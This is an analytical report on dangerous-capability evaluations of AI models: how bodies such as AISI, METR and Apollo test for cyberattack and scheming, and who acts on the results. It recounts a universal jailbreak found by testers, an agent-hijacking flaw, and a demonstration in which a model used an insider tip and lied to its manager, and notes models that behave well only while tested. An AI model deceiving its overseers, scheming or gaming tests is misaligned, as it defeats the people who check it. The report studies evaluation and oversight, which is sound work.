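# Dangerous-capability evaluations and the missing decision-maker in their theories of impact

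## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the bodies that run them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping to make a biological weapon. The models tested are mostly large language models, which are general-purpose systems trained on vast amounts of text that can write code, operate software and work through long tasks. The developer is the company that trains a model and decides on its release, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The evaluator is the body that runs the test, which may be a nonprofit, a firm, a government institute or a team inside the developer.

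The field is only a few years old, and models have changed quickly in that time. In 2023 models completed fewer than 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks set by British government testers. By 2025 they completed about half, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Evaluators hope such measurements will help companies and governments decide what to do about the risks.

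### One test in detail

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of DSIT, tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the main exercise, an attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". To build such simulations, known as cyber ranges, experts set up a network of machines and services and arrange its weaknesses in a chain that leads from first access to a final goal. The Last Ones has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that the whole attack would take humans about 20 hours.

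A model can look weaker than it is when given only a bare instruction, so evaluators try to draw out its best performance, a process they call elicitation. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the usual methods. Testers reword the instructions, adjust the settings that govern the model's output, or train the model further on similar tasks. They may also break its safeguards, which limit what users can get it to do. And they build scaffolding, software that lets the model use tools, manage files and recover from errors. To avoid overstating the model's ability, they develop these methods on one set of tasks and score the model on another. For The Last Ones, AISI explicitly told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt.

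Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Testers can use the step count to see how close a model is to a full takeover before it achieves one.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. For 3 successes in 10, the standard binomial 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. A model that failed all ten times might still have a true success rate as high as 31 per cent. The score is therefore good evidence that the model can do the task, but a poor estimate of how often it would succeed. The exact rate may not matter much for an attacker who can try again: at 30 per cent, five independent attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. This assumes that a failed attempt has no downside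 for the attacker, which is true in The Last Ones but often false elsewhere.

The range has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial systems. Its performance on the ranges was still rising at the 100-million-token limit, and an attacker with more money could use more tokens.

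Scores like these become outdated within months. According to a page from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Kimi K3 solved The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. Four earlier models had also solved it, the most capable of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. AISI has meanwhile built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has endpoint protection and no planted route to the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. However, nobody was monitoring the network for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen,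 Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that relevant tests probably now need active defenders, which makes them far more complex and expensive to build.

Simulation works better for computer networks than for biology. A full test of a harmful biological act would itself be dangerous, so evaluators use proxies. They give the model sets of questions and grade its answers automatically, or ask specialists to probe it in conversation (red-teaming). In an uplift study, they compare how well people do a harmless but related task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. Automated tests take days, while uplift studies can take weeks. AISI warns against basing strong claims on automated tests alone.

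### Capability, propensity and safeguards

AISI instructed Mythos Preview to attack, so the result doesn't show whether the model would attack anyone unprompted. In a comment to NIST, Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI systems, distinguished between a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, and its propensities, which are how likely it is to do those things across different situations. Evaluators often test for both in one exercise. For example, in the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) lists sycophancy and self-preservation among the propensities examined, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight among the capabilities.

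Apollo is best known for its work on scheming, a model's propensity to pretend to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the two organisations found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several leading models.

Safeguards need separate tests, because capability tests often run with the safeguards switched off and so cannot show what an ordinary user could obtain. AISI tested both the capabilities and the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model completed The Last Ones, and AISI's testers also found a universal jailbreak, a single method of bypassing the model's restrictions that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. It took them six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards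 several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

The distinction affects how people can respond to a result. A developer can respond to a high capability score by restricting access, and to a jailbreak by fixing the filter that let it through. If a model has an unwanted propensity, the developer may need to train it further or monitor it more closely. Restricting public access would not stop the model from misbehaving inside the company.

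### The evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, meaning models that act on a computer with little supervision. It first studied what agents can do and has more recently studied whether they might take actions that no human intended. It takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free tokens from them.

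Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It raised money from investors and set up a product arm that sells a tool for monitoring AI agents. Apollo also charges for evaluations. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks clients for fair market value and refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. Refusing such fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a firm that sells tests to developers still has a reason to keep them as customers.

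AISI is by far the best-funded public evaluator. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts its annual budget at about £66 million and the equivalent US agency's at $10 million. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. AISI and CAISI both test OpenAI's models under agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes as voluntary. SecureBio, an American nonprofit, focuses on whether models could help someone make or obtain a dangerous pathogen.

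| Evaluator | Legal form | Funding | Source of access | Main risks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations; a small contract with the European AI Office | Developers, by agreement | Loss of control over AI agents |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since 2026 | Fees, investors, some philanthropy | Developers, by agreement, sometimes inside the company | Scheming and deception |
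| AISI | Directorate of a UK government department | Public money | Developers, by voluntary agreement | Cyberattack, chemical and biological misuse, autonomy, weak safeguards |
| CAISI | Centre within a US government agency | Public money | Developers, by voluntary agreement | Cyberattack, chemical and biological misuse, security of agents |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Mainly philanthropy | Developers, by agreement | Biological misuse |
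| Developers' own teams | Part of the company | The company | Direct | Risks that the company's own safety policy names |

Some of the organisations in the table fund or contract with one another. AISI is one of METR's funders, and it once contracted Apollo Research to develop tests for deception. OpenAI, whose models AISI tests, has put £5.6 million into an AISI-led fund for alignment research, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That money supports outside research projects, and nothing suggests that it has influenced a test result. Still, the outside evaluators all depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

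### Where a result goes

The developer is usually the first to see an outside evaluator's finding. AISI aims to report to the company before the model's release, and to save time its staff draft the report's form and expected main claims before they get access. In July 2025, a CAISI team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take control of the session in about half of attempts. CAISI reported this privately to OpenAI, which credits the collaboration with quick repairs to its products.

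Some findings go into the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Others reach officials in briefings, which leave little public record. AISI's listed tasks include informing policymakers and sharing findings with allied governments. In its comment to NIST, Apollo suggested that evaluators might tell a government agency about noteworthy results by default and consult it before publishing anything that could be misused.

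The last outlet is the public post. AISI published its Zero Energy result on 1 December 2026, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, issued a companion post the same week. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to repair vulnerabilities within hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also acknowledged that the defensive measures he recommended were not new, though the urgency was. Any organisation in the country could by then read about the result from the test network and choose whether to act on it.

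A theory of impact is an account of the steps by which a piece of work should make the world better. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the evaluator runs a test and reports the result, and then a person or body acts on it to prevent harm. METR, for instance, publishes so that the public, governments and companies can "make informed decisions". This report distinguishes recipients from decision-makers. A recipient is anyone who gets a result, whether or not they can act on it. A decision-maker is a recipient who gets the result in time, has the power to act, and would act differently if the result were different. OpenAI was a decision-maker for the flaws in ChatGPT Agent because it could repair them, but only once someone had found them. A civil servant who reads the same finding in a briefing is a recipient but may not be a decision-maker.

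Official accounts seldom specify who will make a decision because of an evaluation result, or what that decision will be. A minister, a developer's head of safety and a hospital's network manager may all receive the same score. DSIT's release on AISI's first trends report, in December 2025, said that the report was not intended to make policy recommendations but would give data to "decision makers in the UK and across the world", and named none of them. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, from May 2026, states that AISI's research "continues to inform UK policymaking" but does not mention a policy.

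## What evaluators say their work will change

Evaluators' first explanations of their work are more specific than the government's press releases. In them, evaluators and their allies describe how a test result should lead to a decision, and several admit that part of this process is missing.

### From a test to a decision

The most complete early account is *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023). Thirteen of its 21 authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of the others came from universities and research nonprofits, including the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team called ARC Evals. The paper addresses harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

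In their scheme, the developer's own staff, outside researchers with access to the model, or independent auditors may run the tests. The results go into a risk assessment, a judgement of how much harm the model could do if the developer trained it further or released it in a certain way. These assessments then "inform (or bind)" the main decisions about training, release and security. The developer also reports the results and assessments to people outside the company.

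Shevlane and colleagues say that before a large training run, the developer should test smaller or earlier models and try to forecast what the new one will be able to do. During the run, it should repeat the tests at regular intervals. If a result is concerning enough, it should delay or pause the run. It could then study how the problem arose, change its training methods or settle for a weaker model. The paper also advises developers not to promise customers or investors a release date, and to have other projects ready to use the idle computers. A company that follows this advice loses less by pausing, so a bad result is more likely to change its plans.

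Before release, the developer must decide whether to offer the model and with which safeguards. It should widen access gradually as evidence of safety builds, and be ready to restrict or withdraw the model later. Some models may need testing before the company's own staff use them, because a model that helps write the company's code could insert hidden vulnerabilities.

People outside the company have a smaller role. Auditors, researchers or regulators could criticise a risk assessment before the model's release. Other developers could avoid a training method that produced a bad result. Regulators might one day keep a list of banned training methods and add to it after a worrying report. For politicians and the public, the authors suggest "educational demonstrations", such as videos of a model doing something alarming.

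The phrase "inform (or bind)" covers two very different cases. If a risk assessment only informs a release decision, the company's leaders consider it alongside their revenue forecasts and their rivals' plans, and they remain free to go ahead. The test then matters only if a different result would have led them to choose differently. If the assessment binds them, someone has already fixed the response, perhaps a regulator with legal powers, or the developer itself through an if-then commitment (a promise to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated threshold). The leaders' opinion of the result then matters much less, unless they can rewrite the rule.

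A test also has to be more reliable if a binding rule depends on it. A rule might, for example, forbid general release of any model that completes The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in at least 5 of 10 attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would reach that threshold by chance about 15 per cent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 50 per cent would stay below it about 38 per cent of the time. An adviser can explain this uncertainty to the person who decides, but a rule has to apply a fixed threshold. More attempts would reduce the sampling error but would not show whether the simulated network resembles a real one.

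Developers under a binding rule would also have a reason to make their models look weaker. They could put little effort into elicitation or train the model on the test. Shevlane and colleagues warn about training on the test and compare it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They also expect tests to miss things. Many months after GPT-3 appeared, researchers discovered that it performed much better when prompted to reason in steps. A model that could recognise a test might behave well only while the test lasted. With tests this unreliable, Shevlane and colleagues had some reason to leave room for judgement.

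They do not leave the matter entirely to developers, however. They suggest that in "mature governance regimes" a company might need approval from an auditor or regulator before a risky training run. They ask policymakers to require external audits of highly capable systems and to write evaluations into the rules on deployment. They also acknowledge that the supply of external auditors was under-developed.

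They say less about the trigger. They never specify how concerning a result must be to count as "sufficiently concerning", or who makes that judgement. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims of its own. This helps because it stops a developer from dismissing a capability because misuse is unlikely. But someone still has to decide which capabilities would be enough, and on that the paper advises developers to write internal policies for "responding appropriately".

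### Apollo Research and the need for authority

Apollo Research set out its own account, *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, in November 2023, when it hoped to become an external auditor of AI companies. In this account, auditors might test a company's models and also review its training plans, release plans, security and management, and even the institutions that regulate it. The document describes one direct effect of the model tests and several indirect ones.

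The direct effect is that evaluators find a dangerous system before it can do damage. This lowers the risk that someone will give it affordances, Apollo's term for opportunities to affect the world, such as an internet connection or public release. Tests that catch only some dangerous systems are still worthwhile because they reduce this risk.

Evaluations could also help indirectly, by improving safety research. Good tests would let a developer's researchers try a method of making a model safer, see whether it worked, and try again. Without them, the developer might release a model with harmful aims and learn of the problem only from an accident, possibly a catastrophic one. This use of evaluations requires little from governments, because the decision-makers are the developer's own researchers, who choose whether to keep or drop a training method. Such choices are frequent and cost the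 company far less than cancelling a release. Apollo's later work with OpenAI on scheming fits this description.

Evaluations could also have an effect by persuading people. Apollo gives the example of a test showing that a model has superhuman hacking skills, or can manipulate its users to obtain large sums of money. Such evidence might convince developers, politicians and the public that the risk is serious, and lead them to propose safety laws or a general slowdown.

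The British government tried this kind of persuasion at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes a demonstration that Apollo built for the event. Researchers put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio and told it that insider trading was illegal. Simulated colleagues then warned it that the company might go bankrupt and passed on a secret tip about a merger. The model bought the shares 70 per cent of the time, and it frequently lied when its manager asked whether it had known about the merger. METR contributed an agent instructed to steal a volunteer student's login details. In one run the agent researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but could not finish setting up an account to send it from.

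AISI wrote that these exercises were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field and were not robust evaluations. It also warned that the trading example did not indicate how likely such behaviour was in real use. A single vivid case may persuade a minister more effectively than a careful average, but it is less useful for choosing a policy.

Apollo also expected audits to spread the benefits of AI. If audits work, they make investment safer and raise public trust, so more people use the technology. This is in tension with another benefit Apollo listed, that audits might delay new models and give safety research more time. Audits could do both if they delayed only the dangerous models. But if they mainly reassure people, they could speed up the whole industry, including the parts that nobody has tested properly.

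Some of the effects on Apollo's list don't depend on an evaluation's results. A company that expects an audit may take more care beforehand, and legally requiring audits would signal to the public that the technology can be dangerous. These effects may be real, but they would be hard to confirm because no one could point to a decision that followed from a finding.

The document is frank about the weak point in its direct route. Auditors could make only non-binding recommendations, and the developers decided whether to follow them. Apollo argued that for audits to be effective, auditors' recommendations must be able to stop a release, and that in the long run regulators should enforce them. It listed eight assumptions on which its theory of impact depends:

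1. Regulations demand external, independent audits.
2. Regulations demand action after concerning results.
3. Researchers can make AI safe by working with systems of roughly the present kind.
4. Audits are not prohibitively expensive.
5. Developers have a safe environment in which to build a system before its audit.
6. Only a handful of organisations can build the most powerful systems.
7. Researchers make progress in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.
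8. Developers do not train their models to pass the audits.

Apollo argues that audits should be compulsory because of the incentives developers and auditors face. As models become more capable, they become more profitable and more dangerous, so developers and auditors will disagree more often. Developers that can choose their auditors will tend to prefer cheap ones, and safety will suffer as auditors compete on price. Auditors with only a few large customers will also be afraid to offend them, as Apollo says happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Apollo would prefer regulators to choose the auditors. It also sees a need for compulsory action, because if recommendations do not lead to measures that improve safety, "there is not much point in doing audits".

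That is a striking admission from an organisation that planned to do audits. It applies mainly to the direct route, since researchers can learn from a test without any law. But the direct route also depends on the persuasive one, because evaluators need laws to give their findings force and hope those findings will help bring the laws about. This reasoning is coherent, and safety rules in other industries have often followed evidence of danger. But it means early evaluations had to work by persuasion, whatever authority evaluators might gain later. Whether any law has since met the two assumptions is a separate question.

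Several of the other assumptions concern whether a decision-maker could act on a result in time. If a system could escape from the company's computers during training, an audit of the finished model would come too late. If anyone with modest resources could build a dangerous model, one developer's decision to hold back would achieve little. And if developers train their models to pass evaluations, a good score would no longer be a reason to release them.

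Even with legal backing, Apollo's theory would be incomplete, because Apollo asks for "specific interventions" after particular results without matching any result to an intervention. Apollo conceded that auditors at the time could tell a developer not to release a model but could not immediately tell it how to fix the problem. That left auditors recommending that developers withhold the model, which was the step developers had most reason to resist.

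### How METR's account has changed

METR's early description of its purpose was very broad. The entry *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, quotes METR's website at the time as saying that METR built the science of assessing risks "so that humanity is informed before developing transformative AI systems". Humanity as a whole can receive information, but it has no forum for making decisions together.

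METR's founder, Beth Barnes, gave a more practical account in mid-2024, in Filan's interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. She said METR's basic mission was to keep dangerous AI from taking the world by surprise. METR did this both by working out which tests to run and by recommending what companies and governments should do with the results. Its main proposal was the responsible scaling policy, a type of if-then commitment in which a developer states what safeguards it must have before it builds or releases more capable models.

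According to Barnes, the proposal grew out of discussions that she and her colleagues Paul Christiano and Hjalmar Wijk began in late 2022 about what a company could reasonably commit to. For a time they favoured a common standard that would prescribe particular safeguards after particular tests, but the companies turned out to be too different. Google, for example, already had teams and isolated machines for protecting Gmail data, while OpenAI would have had to build such a system. A simple standard would have been needlessly strict for some companies, and making it fair would have required many exceptions. METR therefore asked each developer to set its own red lines and hoped that general pressure would tighten them over time.

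This version of METR's theory had most of the parts it needed. The developer would decide whether to stop building more powerful models until its safeguards were good enough, and the red line was the trigger for that decision. When Filan asked what would most improve the existing policies, Barnes asked for clarity about exactly when a company would have to stop. But the theory included no one outside the company who could hold it to its promise, and Barnes said of METR's relationship with the developers, "We have no power to tell them what to do."

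Barnes had thought in much more detail about how a test relates to the harm than about what happens after the test. METR begins with a scenario in which something terrible happens and asks what an AI system would have to do to bring it about. To run copies of itself without permission, for instance, a system would need to find computing power, and perhaps to pay criminals for the use of their servers. METR then designs long, realistic tasks that require similar skills, and tries to derive shorter and cheaper tasks from them. Barnes wanted to know how each step might fail. For what happens after the test, she spoke mostly of recommending, advising and encouraging. That work took up about 10 per cent of METR's effort, and one staff member did most of it. This division of effort made sense for a research group with scientific skills and no official role, but it left the later steps to others.

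Some outsiders had come to think that METR was already auditing the developers. Barnes corrected this in May 2024 in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, writing that METR's early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements and did not amount to meaningful oversight. In the interview with Filan she said that, for oversight, evaluators would need guaranteed access to the models, on terms that allowed a proper test, and permission to disclose something about the results. She knew of no organisation that had all this, and said that nobody should count on METR for oversight until it had all this.

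METR has since turned to wider questions, and its *Progress Report* (2025) gives its aim as producing the first comprehensive assessments of the near-term, industry-wide risk that people will lose control of advanced AI. It is less obvious who would use such an assessment than who would use a test of one model, because a developer can delay its own product but cannot fix the industry's risk alone. A government or several developers acting together could use the assessment, but they would first have to agree on what level of risk was too high.

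METR now describes its mission as discovering and publishing evidence about advanced AI, its risks and how well the measures against them work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". It mentions its work on developers' policies in the past tense, saying that it "prototyped" the approach and that many developers have since adopted policies based on it. It does not say what the public, governments or companies should do at a given level of danger.

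In the newer account, METR suggests that catastrophe might happen because decision-makers fail to see the danger, because some see it but fail to coordinate, or because events move too quickly for anyone to respond once the danger is obvious. It concludes that the world needs early warnings backed by evidence, and ways to verify what developers are doing to reduce risk. Warnings would help decision-makers who have not noticed the danger, but they would be less help to those who have noticed it and fear that their rivals will carry on regardless. Verification is more useful to this second group, because a company or country is more likely to hold back if it can check that others are doing the same. Someone would still have to negotiate an agreement for the evaluators to verify.

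The aim has changed less than the means. In 2024 Barnes wanted to prevent surprise, which is close to METR's current wish for early warnings, but developers' commitments are now less prominent. One could defend this change by arguing that nobody knows who will be ready to act, or when. If an accident made politicians more willing to regulate, they would make better choices with several years of careful measurements. Independent experts might also find faults in a developer's safeguards that its own staff had missed, and the developer could repair them without waiting for a law. The benefit to politicians is difficult to test until they are ready to regulate, but the prediction about repairs is much more definite because one can establish when a repair was made and who made it.

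METR is also concerned about models that the public never sees. Barnes told Wiblin, an interviewer at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that there should not be an arbitrarily large gap between the models that companies have internally and those that anyone has meaningfully overseen. An evaluator that arrives shortly before public release may be too late to affect the decision about whether to keep building or using a model inside the company.

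### AISI as a "secondary check"

The UK government could have given AISI legal powers but chose not to. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper presented to Parliament, sets out the institute's mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It says the institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for any release. Its definition of an evaluation excludes a pass or fail mark and any conditions for deployment.

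The government had several reasons for wanting its own evaluator. Most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests required secret national security knowledge that only governments had. DSIT also argued that governments could not develop effective policy on a technology they did not understand, and that better understanding would "then inform our regulatory framework for AI". It expected an economic benefit too, since safer AI would encourage more people in Britain to adopt it.

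DSIT was fairly precise about who would receive the findings. It listed policymakers, regulators, private companies, international partners and the public, and it promised to share results with other countries in which companies would deploy the models, where this was safe and appropriate. It also said the institute would work with DSIT's Central AI Risk Function to pass up-to-date information into government. Because the paper described no decision that this office could take, this report classes the office as a recipient rather than a decision-maker.

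The paper comes closest to describing a required response in a passage about the companies. DSIT was developing ways for them to respond to AISI's findings, "taking action where governments identify potential risks". In this sequence, AISI reports a finding, a government judges that there is a risk, and the developer acts. The passage does not specify which official makes the judgement, what counts as a risk, or what happens if the company refuses. The companies had given access under voluntary pledges, and the paper proposed no penalty.

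Three months later AISI repeated most of these points and described itself as a "secondary check" and a supplementary layer of oversight. A check can mean a second look or a restraint, and AISI offered a second look. It gave developers feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy and accepted no responsibility for what they released. It kept the details of its methods confidential so that no one could manipulate the tests, and it planned to publish only some of its results.

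Both documents also compare evaluations to an early warning system. A flood warning is useful because the authorities know which water level should set off the alarm, and residents know where to go when they hear it. AISI could measure capabilities and had a list of people to tell. Neither document gives a level of capability at which AISI would raise the alarm, or a plan for what ministers would do next.

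There are good reasons for AISI not to make the decision, but they do not explain why the government left open who would. Ministers, unlike scientists, answer to Parliament for their decisions, so it is reasonable for scientists to supply the evidence and ministers to choose the policy. Companies may also be more willing to open their models to a body that cannot block a release. In 2023, the tests were so new that hardly anyone could have set a sensible threshold.

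### Who would decide what

Across all these documents, the developer's decisions are the easiest to picture. It can pause a training run, delay a release, add a safeguard or tighten its security. Governments appear mostly as an audience for the evidence or as future regulators. Shevlane and colleagues ask governments to take specific steps, such as making audits compulsory, and Apollo would have them choose the auditors. But these steps would set up a system in which results have consequences, rather than respond to a particular result. The proposals in which a finding would lead directly to official action, such as a regulator's veto over a training run, all depend on powers that the documents recommend governments acquire.

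The table compares the accounts. METR has two rows because its emphasis has changed. The last column records gaps that the evaluators or authors pointed out themselves.

| Account | Who would act | What they would decide | What would trigger it | What is left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Developers; in future, auditors and regulators | Whether to pause or change training, limit or withhold a model, or tighten security | A "sufficiently concerning" result | How concerning, and in whose judgement. The authors acknowledge the shortage of auditors and ask governments to require audits. |
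| Apollo Research, 2023 | Developers; in the long run, regulators | Mainly whether to release a system | Evidence of dangerous capabilities or harmful aims | Which result calls for which action. Apollo says that its advice is not binding and needs authority behind it. |
| METR in 2024, as Barnes told Filan | Each developer | Whether to add safeguards or stop building more capable models | Red lines that the developer sets for itself | Who would enforce the red lines. Barnes says that METR cannot. |
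| METR in 2026 | The public, governments and companies | "Informed decisions", with no examples | An early warning, at no stated level | Which body would act, and how. METR says that decision-makers may see the danger and still fail to coordinate. |
| AISI, in the papers by DSIT and AISI, 2023–24 | Developers for releases; governments for policy | Whether to release a model; how to regulate AI in general | "Potential risks" that governments identify | Which official judges the risk, and what follows if a company refuses. Both papers say that AISI is not a regulator. |

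## When a test result can change a decision

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by seeing a test result before choosing. Health economists use it to decide whether another study of a treatment would be worth its cost. It also suits dangerous-capability evaluations, because they take time and money and their supporters expect the results to change somebody's decision.

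### The definition

The calculation starts from a loss, which is a number for how bad each outcome would be. Without a test, the decision-maker takes the action with the lowest expected loss, meaning the average over everything that might be true, weighted by probability. With a test, the decision-maker can take one action after one result and another action after a different one. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, define the value of a planned study as the first expected loss minus the second:

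V = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − Eᵣ{ minₐ E[L(a, θ) | r] }

Here a is the action, θ is the unknown fact (such as whether a model is dangerous), L is the loss and r is the test result. E means the expected value, and "min" means the lowest expected value that any available action gives. In the second term, the decision-maker makes the best choice for each possible result, and the formula then averages over those results.

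V is never negative for someone who uses the result well, because they can always ignore it. It is zero if the same action is best whatever the result. V leaves out the price of the test, which Jackson and colleagues subtract afterwards to see whether the test is worth running.

Great uncertainty alone does not make a test valuable. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) estimate how many strokes a population would avoid each year if pollution from transport fell by half, with a 95 per cent range of 118 to 806. An authority that would back a policy that halved this pollution if it prevented more than 50 strokes a year would gain almost nothing from a better estimate, though it might gain a great deal if it required 400.

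Both papers also cover problems in which nobody is choosing between policies and the only decision is which estimate to report. The loss is then the variance of the estimate, so almost any careful measurement has some value, including a chart of how fast AI models are improving. But this may not show that evaluations are useful when nobody acts on them. To compare a more precise estimate with its cost, someone has to say how much they would pay for the extra precision, which is hard to do without some later choice in mind.

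### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer's new model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100. Holding the model back causes a loss of 20, whether or not it is dangerous, because the developer loses revenue and users go without it. A test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones.

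Without the test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 10 and holding it back has a loss of 20, so releasing it is the better choice.

Suppose there are 1,000 such models, of which 100 are dangerous. The test flags 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the 900 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 47 per cent chance of being dangerous (80 out of 170). Releasing it would lead to an average loss of 47, so it is better to hold it back, at a loss of 20. Of the 830 models that the test doesn't flag, only 20 are dangerous, and releasing one leads to an average loss of 2.4. The total loss is 3,400 from holding back the 170 flagged models and 2,000 from releasing the 20 dangerous models that the test missed. The average loss is 5.4 per model, compared with 10 without the test, so the test is worth 4.6 per model. A perfect test would be worth 8.

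A test result can change the decision if it moves the probability that the model is dangerous across a cut-off. That cut-off is the loss from holding the model back divided by the loss from the harm, and holding the model back is better when the probability is above it. Here the cut-off is 20/100, or 20 per cent. The probability starts at 10 per cent and a flag raises it to 47 per cent, so a flag changes the decision from releasing the model to holding it back.

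Now suppose that holding back costs 50, perhaps because a rival would take the customers. The cut-off rises to 50 per cent, and a flagged model, at 47 per cent, falls just short. The developer releases the model whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing, even if the developer reads the result carefully and believes it.

Suppose holding the model back costs 20 again, but the developer bears only 30 of the 100 in harm and strangers bear the rest. The developer will then hold the model back only if the probability of harm is above 20/30, or 67 per cent. A flag from the test doesn't raise the probability that far, so the developer releases the model anyway and the test is worth nothing to it. Someone who counted the whole 100 would hold the flagged model back and would gain 4.6 from the test. The decision-maker is missing in this case because society would act on the result, but the developer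 decides whether to release the model.

| Terms of the decision | Best choice without the test | After a flag | After no flag | Value of the test to whoever decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back costs 20; harm costs 100 | Release | Hold back | Release | 4.6 |
| Holding back costs 50 | Release | Release | Release | 0 |
| Holding back costs 20; the developer bears only 30 of the harm | Release | Release | Release | 0 |
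| Holding back costs 5 | Hold back | Hold back | Release | 2.15 |
| Holding back costs 2 | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back | 0 |

The example counts the whole 20 as a loss to both the developer and society. If part of it is only profit that moves to a competitor, society loses less by waiting and has more reason to act on a flag.

Economists have studied both halves of this problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause tend to take too little care. A company with assets of 30 cannot lose more than 30, even if the courts hold it liable for 100. Information can also be worth different amounts to its owner and to everyone else. Jaffe and Rubinstein, in *The Value of Information in Impersonal and Personal Markets*, restate Jack Hirshleifer's result that traders profit from new private information although new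 public information would have no social value. The developer's situation is the reverse, since the information has social value but no private value.

A more independent evaluator would not solve this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that a developer's incentives to release a model can diverge from sound judgement about precautions, and that outside auditors can separate the assessment from those incentives. That helps if the developer would otherwise bias the test. In the example, though, the developer accepts the result and still releases the model. Having an auditor measure the danger would not change what the developer would lose by withholding the model.

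A more accurate test can change the developer's decision only if the developer bears enough of the harm. If the test wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of safe models, a flagged model would have an 82 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the developer that bears 30 of the harm would hold it back. But if the developer bore less than 20, no test would change its choice, because it would lose less by releasing even a model it knew to be dangerous than by holding it back. Changing the decision would then require making the developer bear more of the harm or giving the decision to someone else.

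These figures also assume that people use the result correctly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal by what it could achieve if someone used it optimally, and notes that people may give it too much or too little weight. A hurried executive might think that because the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, a flagged model is 80 per cent likely to be dangerous. When holding back a model carries a loss of 50, that executive would hold back flagged models, and the expected loss would be 10.5, more than the 10 from never testing.

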